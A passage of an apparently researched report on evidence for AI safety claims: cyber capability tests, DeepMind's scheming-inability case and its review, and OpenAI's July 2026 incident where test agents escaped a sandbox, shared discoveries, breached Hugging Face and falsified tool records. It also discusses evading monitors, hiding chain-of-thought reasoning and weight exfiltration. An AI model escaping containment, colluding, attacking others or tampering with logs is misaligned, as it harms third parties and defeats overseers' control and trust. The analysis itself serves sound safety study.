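| No OpenAI model had reached Critical, though one had reached High | 5 February 2026 | August 2026 (doubt), 1 September 2026 (finding) | 6 to 7 months |
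| No model had completed The Last Ones | February or March 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months at most |
| No model had beaten Zero Energy | First use | First use | None |

The period in the first row starts when the template was published, and the period in the third row starts when AISI first published range results. Both statements had been true for some time before those dates, but a developer could not have cited the range results until AISI had them.

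AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

A result about a single model can last longer. GPT-5.6 Sol may never beat Zero Energy under the conditions AISI used, unless someone finds a better way to elicit its abilities. But a developer also needs evidence about its next model, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have been a poor guide to that. It failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. When models either always fail or always pass a test, developers can't use earlier results to see the change coming.

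A developer could instead try to forecast how long its margin will last. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long human experts need, that models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. If progress is steady,

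months of validity = doubling time × log₂(margin)

where the margin is the length of task at which a model becomes dangerous, divided by the length it can manage now. In an invented example, a developer wanted its evidence to last a year and used the November estimate. It needed a margin of 2.8. With the February estimate, the same margin would last only seven months, and a full year would require a margin of 5.9. The calculation is optimistic about how much the developer knows, because nobody has established a task length at which a model becomes dangerous.

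### Costs of running, building and elicitation

Running a capability test is cheap. GPT-5.5 solved one hard task from AISI's set of 95 capture-the-flag challenges in under eleven minutes for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If every successful run on Zero Energy had cost the median, the total would have been about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $4,700 for GPT-6 Astra.

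Building a harder test costs far more. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. If five people had worked on it full-time at $15,000 a month each (the headcount and pay are invented), the work would have cost $375,000, more than fifty times the cost of all the successful runs.

The five months of building time may matter more than the money. AISI estimated in February that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling in slightly less time than that. At that rate, testers who start building a range today have to design it for models that can complete tasks about twice as long, or it will be out of date when it opens. Zero Energy was never valid as inability evidence for the Astra models, so for that purpose there was no period of use over which to spread its cost.

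Good elicitation is expensive in a different way, partly because of the computing power it needs. AISI found that models did better on its cyber tasks when it let them use more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. For its February estimate of the doubling time, it assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. At the same price per token, a run limited to 2.5 million would have cost about $6. Even the fastest successful run cost about $50, so runs with that limit would probably all have failed, and a developer might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

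The rest of the cost is the skilled work of building scaffolding, training the model on examples and reading its transcripts. Goemans and colleagues say that experiments measuring how much a model helps human attackers are especially expensive. A developer needs this work mainly when the model fails, because poor elicitation could explain the failure. When the model succeeds, testers need only check that it did not cheat, which is necessary because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

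Containment adds to the cost of these tests. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during what was meant to be a routine test. The exercise involved seven models, two ranges and 122 runs. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. Inability evidence about cyberattacks therefore depends on security evidence, because testers need to know that the model cannot get out of the test.

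### Uses of a test that a model has beaten

Developers can still use a test that a model has beaten to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI slowed Astra's release and limited access to its most powerful cyber tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the preliminary evidence about Astra as one of two developments that made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent.

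A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. OpenAI publicly raised the possibility of a Critical rating less than a month before confirming it, which is little time to build new safeguards. The High rating in February came about six months earlier and was a better warning. A developer that uses capability tests as triggers should set the trigger well below the level at which it would need the safeguards.

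The test results also help show what the safeguards must withstand. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run suggests that a monitor may have about five hours to detect a similar attack and get someone to respond, or less if the attacker uses better scaffolding. The cost would deter almost nobody, since the non-expert in the 2024 template, with a budget of $1,000, could pay for five median runs and have $160 left. Whether that person could carry out an attack would then depend on the safeguards and the target's defences.

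OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. Fewer attempts now succeed, but each success could do more damage. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI makes repeated attempts harder with measures such as stricter refusals for accounts it considers high-risk and monitoring that takes earlier conversations into account. These safeguards may also block legitimate work by mistake.

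Testers can also get more from an old test by changing it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would let testers measure a model's skill at getting in separately from its skill at moving around afterwards. Tests with many levels of difficulty can measure progress for longer than a single network can. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in the company's FrontierCyber set and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra did not solve leave room to measure stronger models, although a model that fails them would not necessarily be safe.

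Defenders outside the company also get a warning from these tests. Haigh cited AISI findings that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to six months behind the frontier, and he expected some to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. By then, organisations will need defences that work even when the attacker's model has no safeguards.

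## DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind used inability evidence more ambitiously, to rule out severe harm from scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities a successful schemer would need, so they did not have to show that its goals were good, which is much harder. Six outside reviewers published a long critique in April 2026. In October, Google DeepMind reported that it could not rule out that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, was approaching a level at which misalignment becomes a real risk.

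### The argument

Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its rules for handling severe risks, defines stealth as the ability to "circumvent basic oversight mechanisms" and situational awareness as the ability to "discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting".

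The high bar for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* summarises it, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. For situational awareness, Phuong and colleagues appealed to expert consensus. They were considering a model that Google uses internally and that might sabotage code, research or decisions.

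The model only has to lack one of the two abilities for the case to hold, so two modest test results can combine into a fairly strong one. In a hypothetical example, tests give 80% confidence that a model lacks top human-level stealth and 80% confidence that it lacks basic awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both abilities is 20% × 20%, or 4%, so the second step, that it lacks at least one, holds with 96% confidence. But a reader who is only 70% confident in the first step, that severe harm requires both abilities, gets at most 70% confidence from the whole case, however good the tests are.

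### Sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming* describes a stealth task in which a model acting as a personal assistant has to make its user miss an important meeting without getting caught. A model passes a stealth test if it does better than "the top 50% of human baselines", which presumably means better than the median person. This pass mark is cautious for a claim about top human ability, because a model that cannot beat a typical person is well short of the best. But there were few human participants, and their results were noisy.

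The awareness tests require a model to overcome an obstacle in its own setup without being told to. For example, it might have to remove a limit on how much text it can produce. The model works as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes its own code.

The tested models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not show concerning levels of either ability. But the test results did not all agree, and the reviewers found that the tests provided fewer independent pieces of evidence than there were tests.

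Two stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim real support because Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both. In "cover your tracks", a model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, alter or delete the traces and complete the cover-up undetected. In "classifier evasion", it has to phrase prohibited content so that an active monitor misses it. A third test, of long-term strategic rule-breaking, gave weaker support because a model could fail it through poor planning alone. The reviewers considered the other two tests weak evidence against the claim. In one, "decision sabotage", models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, though this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

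Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether a model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Adding the two useful stealth tests gives about five pieces of supporting evidence out of sixteen.

They graded the evidence separately for each step from a test score to a claim about real use.

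| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability that matters in real use | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the bottom row. For awareness, the reviewers judged the poor results only slightly more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it, a likelihood ratio not far above 1. A model with the ability might still fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. It might also acquire awareness gradually over many sessions, which single-session tests would miss.

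### Four person-months of review

The six reviewers put in about four person-months over three months. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, helped develop their method. The reviewers had little access to Google DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter the confirmation bias of people reviewing their own work.

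The review would have cost $60,000 at the $15,000 per person-month used earlier for AISI's test-builders, a rate that is also invented. Phuong and colleagues had informally limited their case to "immediate successors" within four months. Spread over those four months, the review would add $15,000 a month to the cost of the evidence. It would also take three of the four months, so a developer could rely on a reviewed case for only one.

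A shorter review might have found many of the same problems. Many of those the reviewers later described in detail were among their doubts when they first read the case independently. With closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent part of their time building their own model of the system and list of ways it could cause harm. A developer that supplied both at the start would probably get a shorter and more useful review.

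The review came out eleven months after the case. By then, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), published in February, had described Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. The review could still improve the next safety case, but it was too late to inform the original decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers were unsure whether the case played any part in that decision.

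### Objections that damage the argument

Severe harm may not require much stealth. The reviewers give two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a single bad change went through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, even though nobody had hidden anything.

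The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe economic harm. Both events were also accidents. Very few of the enormous number of changes that software companies make cause a disaster, so a hostile model would have to find one that was very damaging but looked ordinary. Intent makes such a change easier to find, though, and the model would need to stay hidden only until the change took effect.

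A third case, which the reviewers mention only briefly, fits better because an employee under ordinary oversight deliberately hid what he was doing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders had concealed his bets. These cases refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight can never cause severe harm, but they don't show how much skill it would take to sabotage Google on purpose.

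The comparison with employees has other problems, several of which Phuong and colleagues raised. AI systems work faster than people and produce more than anyone can carefully review. Many copies of a model may make the same mistake at once. Staff may also trust AI-written code too much, and companies save money by checking it less.

The system around a model can also supply abilities the model lacks. A prompt, a stored memory or a leaked password may give it information it could not have discovered on its own, and scaffolding can link actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. The reviewers divided the deployed system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind tested only one of these, the language model itself.

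For this reason, the reviewers argued that a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm. A stealthy model might get the facts it needs from its prompt, and a model with awareness but little stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both. The same test results would then make a much weaker case. In the invented example, confidence that the model lacks both is 80% × 80%, or 64%, compared with 96% that it lacks at least one.

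The two sets of tests may also fail together. A model with hidden situational awareness could recognise the tests and underperform on all sixteen. The doubts in the example would then not be independent, and the chance that the model has both abilities could be as high as 20% instead of 4%. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found that the team had used no technique to rule it out. This was probably a small worry for a model from early 2025, but it grows as models improve, and the awareness tests would not reveal a model that was hiding its awareness.

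The reviewers also doubted that behavioural tests could ever be enough for such a serious claim. Safety engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. Showing this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. That standard suits machines that fail at random better than claims of inability, because a model that lacks a skill will lack it in every trial. Even so, sixteen tests cover few of the ways a model might use stealth or awareness.

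### Objections that ask for more documentation

Other objections concern what DeepMind left out. Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, which included more than 100 deaths as well as the $1 billion loss. Phuong and colleagues also did not specify whether the "AI model" included its tools, memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products with billions of users, such as Android and Chrome. DeepMind could answer these questions in a few pages without running another test.

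The missing description of oversight is more serious, because the first step of the argument depends on that oversight. The reviewers could not tell who checked the model's work, how quickly anyone could intervene or who could shut the model down. A description would have shown whether Google's oversight was strong enough to support the argument.

DeepMind could also have documented the period of validity more fully by listing events that would end the case early, such as a jump in test scores or wider use of the model. A list would not have made the evidence last longer, however, because developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on the model lacking. Situational awareness makes agents more useful. Planning and creativity help with ordinary work as well as with evading oversight, and understanding what other people believe helps in conversation as well as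 in deception. Commercial progress therefore weakens this evidence even if nobody intends to build a stealthier model.

Ten of the twenty specific doubts on the reviewers' list came from DeepMind's own paper, including the problems with comparing AI systems to employees and the risk of deliberate underperformance. Phuong and colleagues argued that the case would still hold in the near future, but they did not estimate how much risk the doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

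Google DeepMind changed its policy in April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had treated misalignment in an exploratory way, with only illustrative levels and safeguards. The 2026 version introduced a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This answers part of the objection about validity because it identifies a point where the inability argument no longer applies.

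### Gemini 4 Argon and loss of control

Six months later, Google had a model that might be close to that level. Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, says "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". "Unmitigated" means without safeguards. One of the thresholds was the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

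Under this wording, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon was approaching the level, or that a model at that level could lead to a serious loss of human control. Argon may still be below it, but a developer that cannot show how far below the level its model is has no safety margin to use in an inability case.

So the argument lasted at most about 17 months for Google's newest models, from May 2025 to October 2026, and possibly much less, because Google released other models in between. Had the review stayed useful for all 17 months, its invented cost would have been about $3,500 a month instead of $15,000. Google DeepMind also published the tests, so other developers can reuse them without paying to build their own. The evidence was fairly cheap, but it only weakly supported the most important claim.

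The 2026 framework sets out which arguments can replace inability once a model reaches the tracked level. Google DeepMind can accept the remaining risk if safeguards reduce it enough (a control argument) or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous (a trustworthiness argument). The company also has to reassess the risk periodically and consider high-risk uses inside Google. If the risk from internal use is too high, the company has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

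Google DeepMind used both kinds of evidence for Argon. It assessed the model's tendencies and, separately, the overall risk of losing control of its models. According to thezvi, it treats alignment as the main defence and uses control to limit the damage if alignment fails. Monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and a dedicated team responds to alerts. The company avoids training the model directly against these monitors because that might teach it to hide its reasoning.

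This approach doesn't depend on the claim that only a model highly skilled at stealth could do serious harm, and if one kind of evidence fails, the others may still hold. It still shares some weaknesses with the 2025 case. Argon is much better than earlier Gemini models at recognising tests, and the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. Argon can also often evade monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

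Outsiders may find the new argument harder to check. The framework requires a safety case only at higher "critical" levels, so a model at the tracked level needs a risk assessment but no structured argument. Thezvi warns that holistic assessments work in companies with a strong safety culture but fail completely in others. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The 2025 case was weak, but its steps were clear enough that six people with almost no inside access could find where it might fail.

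## Isolation and security in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Capability tests and control measures both depend on a model staying where its developer puts it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skill at OpenAI escaped an environment that the company had cut off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack. OpenAI's barriers had first failed weeks earlier, and some of its staff had seen signs of the failure.

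### What OpenAI relied on

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that protect its public products, because those would have hidden what the models could do. It therefore relied almost entirely on the sandbox to contain them. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" this sandbox, but it gave no results from those tests, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they were.

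The controls had a fairly modest purpose. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they addressed uncontrolled network traffic, visits to forbidden sites and poor records of what models did online. OpenAI also had to keep the environment useful, and agents often needed to install software, so their sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied it.

### From the first message to detection

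OpenAI's two accounts give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet from an environment that should have been offline |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared software service |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
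| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | Agents find working credentials of Hugging Face users and share them |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and a security alert starts an investigation |
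| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach, tells the company and goes public |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Hugging Face found the breach before OpenAI did. The alert on 19 July was about OpenAI's own systems. It came six days after the last activity at Hugging Face and 54 days after agents first reached the internet.

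### METR's investigation

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise, so the findings are relevant to security mainly because they show what kind of attacker the sandbox faced.

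About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt at the task, and the others learned from the results. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal this behaviour.

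The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already worked out answers that OpenAI's automatic grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had reached those answers. They broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about the grader. A developer who expects agents to attack only when they stand to gain would have missed this threat.

METR also found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, which affects how far investigators can trust their own records. The cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile fully with METR's finding, though OpenAI may have meant that agents failed to alter records after the fact, and METR found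 no successful case of that either.

### Why the validation did not carry over

OpenAI says the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. A sandbox will pass validation whether it is sound or has flaws that the testers lack the skill to find, so passing gives almost no evidence that it would contain a more skilled attacker.

Sharing made the problem much worse. In an invented example, an escape takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of making any one of them.

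| Attackers | Chance of an escape |
|---|---|
| One agent | One in a billion |
| 1,200 agents that cannot communicate | About one in 830,000 |
| 1,200 agents that share every discovery | About 34% |

In the last row, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the 1,200 agents makes a given discovery, so the chance that they make all three is 70% × 70% × 70%, or about 34%. The example assumes that the discoveries are independent and that agents can work on them in any order. Real attacks fit these assumptions less neatly, but testers who studied isolated agents could still have measured each agent's skill correctly and badly misjudged the risk.

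The tasks put unusual pressure on the sandbox. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not finish the assigned work looked for another way, and those with larger reasoning budgets, some far larger than OpenAI offers its customers, were more likely to join the message board. A sandbox validated with short, solvable tasks would have faced much less pressure.

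The earlier leaks may also have influenced the research model that drove the breach. It was trained while agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A developer therefore can't treat a leak during training as separate from the security of later tests.

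OpenAI now argues that checking a security guarantee once is not enough, because routine changes to a sandbox can open new gaps. Its own repair in July shows how briefly a fix can last. Agents reached the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and the hacking tests had resumed only on 7 July.

Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, also criticised one-off assessment, saying that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds (Ramesh, *When the sandbox won't hold*, 2026). He wanted each newly acquired capability to prompt a fresh decision about which tools the model may use and whether the task should continue.

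### Missed warnings and monitors that were not running

Well before the breach, OpenAI had evidence that the sandbox was failing. On 8 May, an agent tried to get around its lack of internet access and failed. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

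The outage in early July gave OpenAI another chance to catch the problem. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they removed the access and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response did not realize that agents had been working together, so they fixed a flaw and then ran the same kind of agents again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The Stack also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

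A written safety case could have helped here if it had included an expiry condition. The claim that agents could not reach the internet was false by 26 May. If the case had required a halt once that claim was false, nobody on call would have had to decide in June whether the activity was serious enough to justify one.

OpenAI also had monitors reading models' chains of thought in many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An alert would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

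Other organisations have had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape sandboxes in internal tests. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber testing, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The cost of the response

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume and which needed further changes first.

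OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. As of 18 August, four weeks after the company had traced the breach to its own agents, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads were waiting for environments that met the new standard. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to these environments.

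According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figures. OpenAI would have incurred part of the cost anyway, because it was also preparing for Astra's possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the measures as a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach.

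A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, which brings the total to about 25 days. If each day of delay cost a developer $3 million (an invented figure), 25 days would cost $75 million, enough to pay 200 security engineers for just over two years at the rate of $15,000 per person-month used earlier. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for prevention, since a developer can use idle computers and researchers for other work during a pause, and the engineers might not have prevented the breach.

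Finding out what had happened was expensive too. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR used AI models to analyse them. METR estimates that this took about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The models also made errors that took the researchers a while to notice.

### New layers of isolation

In its new design, OpenAI assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the physical one. One set of network restrictions applies at the sandbox and a second, independent set to the whole cluster. Neither the workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own restrictions.

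The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share, which may matter more than the extra barriers. In July, the agents had separate sandboxes but used the same software service, so compromising it could affect them all. Dung and Mai's comparison of independent and linked safeguards suggests that another layer adds little if it fails in the same conditions as the first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that accounts keep even when they don't need them.

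To keep the evidence current, OpenAI uses its own models to attack these barriers. In the first tests, according to Asianet Newsable, the company's red-team agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses its agents had found and barred internet access during frontier training, which resumed on 1 October.

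After the incident, OpenAI said it had found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is narrower than a claim of isolation, because there could still be a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that would set off an alarm. OpenAI's security evidence therefore now depends partly on its monitoring evidence and on staff acting on alerts.

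Even so, this testing is stronger evidence than the original validation. The red team has found real flaws, so a clean result from it would be informative. It should also become more skilled with each new model, whereas a fixed test becomes outdated.

The method's weakness is that the testers are models. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and could not rule out that it had misled them, since agents running on the same model had joined in the attack. A model testing its developer's barriers might likewise withhold a flaw it found. Developers can verify the flaws a model reports, but they cannot tell whether it left any out. They could plant known flaws and count how many the model reports, although a model that recognised the planted ones might report only those.

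### The protection of model weights

A sandbox limits what a running model can do. Control arguments depend on weight security because it prevents anyone from copying the model and running it without the developer's safeguards.

A failure of weight security is also much harder to reverse. OpenAI was able to shut down the agents on 19 July, 11 days after they regained internet access. If a model or an intruder had sent a copy of the weights to an outside server during those 11 days, no shutdown at OpenAI would have stopped that copy.

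Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest kind of attack that a developer's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attack | Attacker's approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
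| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The last column shows the attacker's budget, not the cost of the defence. Nevo and colleagues said that level 5 security was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

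Anthropic cited that judgement in February 2026 when it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks. It gave level 5 as an example of protection that a company might be unable to achieve alone. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and those plans include research into unconventional ways of reaching much higher security. A developer therefore has to begin work on the top levels years before a safety case can rely on it.

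RAND's levels can also become outdated while the defences stay the same. A budget of $10,000 puts an attacker at level 2, but it would pay for 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network. Because that test had easier conditions, this doesn't show that such an attacker could steal a frontier model, but it does suggest that money buys far more skill than it did in 2024. A developer that claims level 3 should therefore have to test the claim against people using current models.

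The scale also describes human attackers, but OpenAI's agents were already inside the company's research environment. If a model gained control of the systems around its weights, defences against outsiders would do little to stop it from taking them.

Protecting weights also requires knowing where all the copies are. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every workload using the research model's family and locked down the weights by 23 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version of the model. It later moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. These restrictions limited other evidence, because METR could not question the model that had driven the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

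### Measures that last and measures that need retesting

The longest-lasting measures remove something an attacker could use. An agent cannot misuse a credential that is not in its environment, however capable it is, and removing a shared service leaves it fewer ways out than patching the service. OpenAI's ban on internet access during frontier training is one such measure. OpenAI still has to check that the ban works in practice, since the environment that failed in May was also supposed to be offline. But a simple barrier with few connections leaves less to check.

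These measures make AI systems less useful, which is why Clymer and colleagues rated isolation low on scalability. Agents in training can often work without the live internet if the developer supplies stored copies of what they need, but a customer's assistant usually can't. Strict isolation should therefore last longer as evidence about training and testing than as evidence about a released product.

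Limits on outgoing data can also hold up well because model weights are large. For example, if a model's weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the cluster, copying the whole model out would take 100 days. By comparison, 11 days passed before OpenAI's alert in July. A more capable model might compress its weights or find another way out, but greater skill alone would not let it send data faster than an enforced limit allows.

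Developers should retest software barriers after each significant change to the environment and before running a more capable model in it. Sandboxes, firewalls, permission settings and supporting services all depend on having no flaws that a stronger model could find, and a routine update can change any of them. Quarterly tests would be too slow, because a research model exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet on 2 September, 15 days after OpenAI had described its new controls.

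Authority to stop a run doesn't depend on outsmarting the model, so it need not weaken as models improve. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the affected activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Previously, staff needed a reason to stop, and on 27 June they decided they didn't have one. The new rule takes little effort to adopt, although false alarms will interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI may have to shorten the 30-minute limit as agents get faster, and it is working on systems that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

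## OpenAI's monitoring of its own models after the incident

OpenAI had no monitors running on the hacking test that its agents escaped from in July 2026. By late October it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, as well as all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The new system caught a real escape in September. OpenAI has published figures for the system's cost and speed, but it gave no detection rates when it described the system in October.

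### Four automated stages and a human response

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated stages, which pass suspicious activity along until it reaches a person.

| Stage | What it does | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Small classifiers check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns each time it produces a token | Monitored activity outside frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use |
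| Reviewing model | A second AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic |
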